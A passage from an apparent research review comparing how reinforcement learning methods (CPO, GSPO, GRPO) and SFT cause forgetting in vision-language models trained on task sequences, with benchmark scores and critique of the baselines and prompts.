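| MathVista (mathematics) | 56.9 | 51.3 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 65.0 | 48.4 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 75.9 |
| CharXiv (describing charts) | 71.6 | 40.6 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 75.3 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 82.9 | 66.8 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 85.3 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 68.2 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 59.9 | 49.4 |

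CPO builds on GSPO, so the fairest measure of its effect is the difference between their averages, 64.3 for CPO and 50.9 for GSPO. CPO's average is also 4.8 points above the starting model's, but the model did not improve on every task. Its accuracy on RealWorldQA fell from 68.2% to 49.4%, a loss that the 17-point gain on MathVista nearly cancels in the average. GSPO, which has no protection against forgetting, scored about 10 points higher than CPO on RealWorldQA.

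CPO has no direct way to protect such abilities. It marks no weights during the first task, and later marks depend only on the tasks in the sequence. A weight that matters for street scenes but not for medical images or mazes may never be marked. The sequence included mathematics and charts, so it is less surprising that scores rose there. But this doesn't explain why CPO did worse than GSPO on everyday scenes. CPO's RealWorldQA score also fell at 8B, from 66.9 to 61.8, but rose slightly at 2B.

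The average is even more misleading for the 2B model. It was 50.1 before training and 50.0 after CPO, but counting fell from 83.3 to 65.4 and chart description from 61.0 to 46.1. Gains in mathematics offset most of these losses.

Another problem with comparing SFT and reinforcement learning here is that the prompts and answer formats differ. Luo and colleagues told the SFT model to give only the final answer, in both training and testing, so that SFT would not need reasoning written by people or other models. Every model trained by reinforcement learning reasoned first. The gap between 44.9 and 53.1 therefore combines the effect of the training method with the effect of reasoning before answering.

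The prompt can make a large difference to the untrained 4B model's scores. On mazes, it scored 3.3% when answering directly and 20.8% after reasoning. On medical images, it did better when answering directly, at 57.4% against 48.7%. SFT also looks like a weak baseline here, since training on charts lowered chart accuracy from 41.6% to 34.6% immediately afterwards.

The paper does not state which prompt it used for the "before training" scores, and some of them look too low. The untrained 8B model scored 50.8 on MathVista and 76.7 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, while the untrained 4B model scored 56.9 and 87.2. A larger model of the same family should not be ten points worse at recognising objects, so the scoring program may have misread some of its answers. If the starting scores are too low, some of CPO's apparent improvement comes only from a change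 of format, and the losses under SFT and GRPO are larger than they appear.

### What the disagreement depends on

Luo and colleagues agree with the optimistic studies that SFT usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes so little that developers can ignore it, and the answer probably depends on how new the tasks are. Chen and colleagues saw this in a simple simulation that represented a model as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old curve almost intact when the new task was close to what the model could already do, but began to damage it as the distance grew. Luo and colleagues deliberately chose distant tasks, but they also changed the model and the kinds of question, so their results don't show how much of the difference from Lai and colleagues' results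 is due to novelty. Training one model on a set of old datasets and a set of new ones, matched for difficulty and question type, would isolate the effect of novelty.

The number of tasks matters too, but perhaps less than which task comes next. Both text-only studies trained on one new task and then tested general skills, while Luo and colleagues trained on five. Their GSPO model lost only 1.5 points on medical images when it learned the mazes, but training on one more task then destroyed a large part of its maze skill. However, they report only one task order.

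Forgetting may also depend on how much of the network developers train. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports very little forgetting in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning on one task after another, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. This simple approach often beat methods designed to prevent forgetting. Luo and colleagues updated all the weights and did not try LoRA, so it is unclear whether their tasks would still cause severe forgetting if the models were trained with LoRA.

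The remaining question is whether to measure KL divergence on old prompts or new ones. A bound on old prompts is compatible with a correlation on new ones, since a model that changes a lot on a new task will often have changed elsewhere too. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, offer some support for measuring it on the new task. They trained vision-language models to recognise new categories and new styles of image in sequence. Among answers that earned the same reward, divergence from the previous task's model varied widely and correlated strongly with forgetting. GRPO scores these answers equally, so it doesn't favour the ones that would change the model least.

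If a developer has no old data, divergence on the new task may be the only warning of forgetting, and it can miss forgetting like that seen on the mazes. With a few hundred old questions, the developer can measure forgetting directly by checking the model's accuracy on them, and doesn't need either kind of divergence to detect it.
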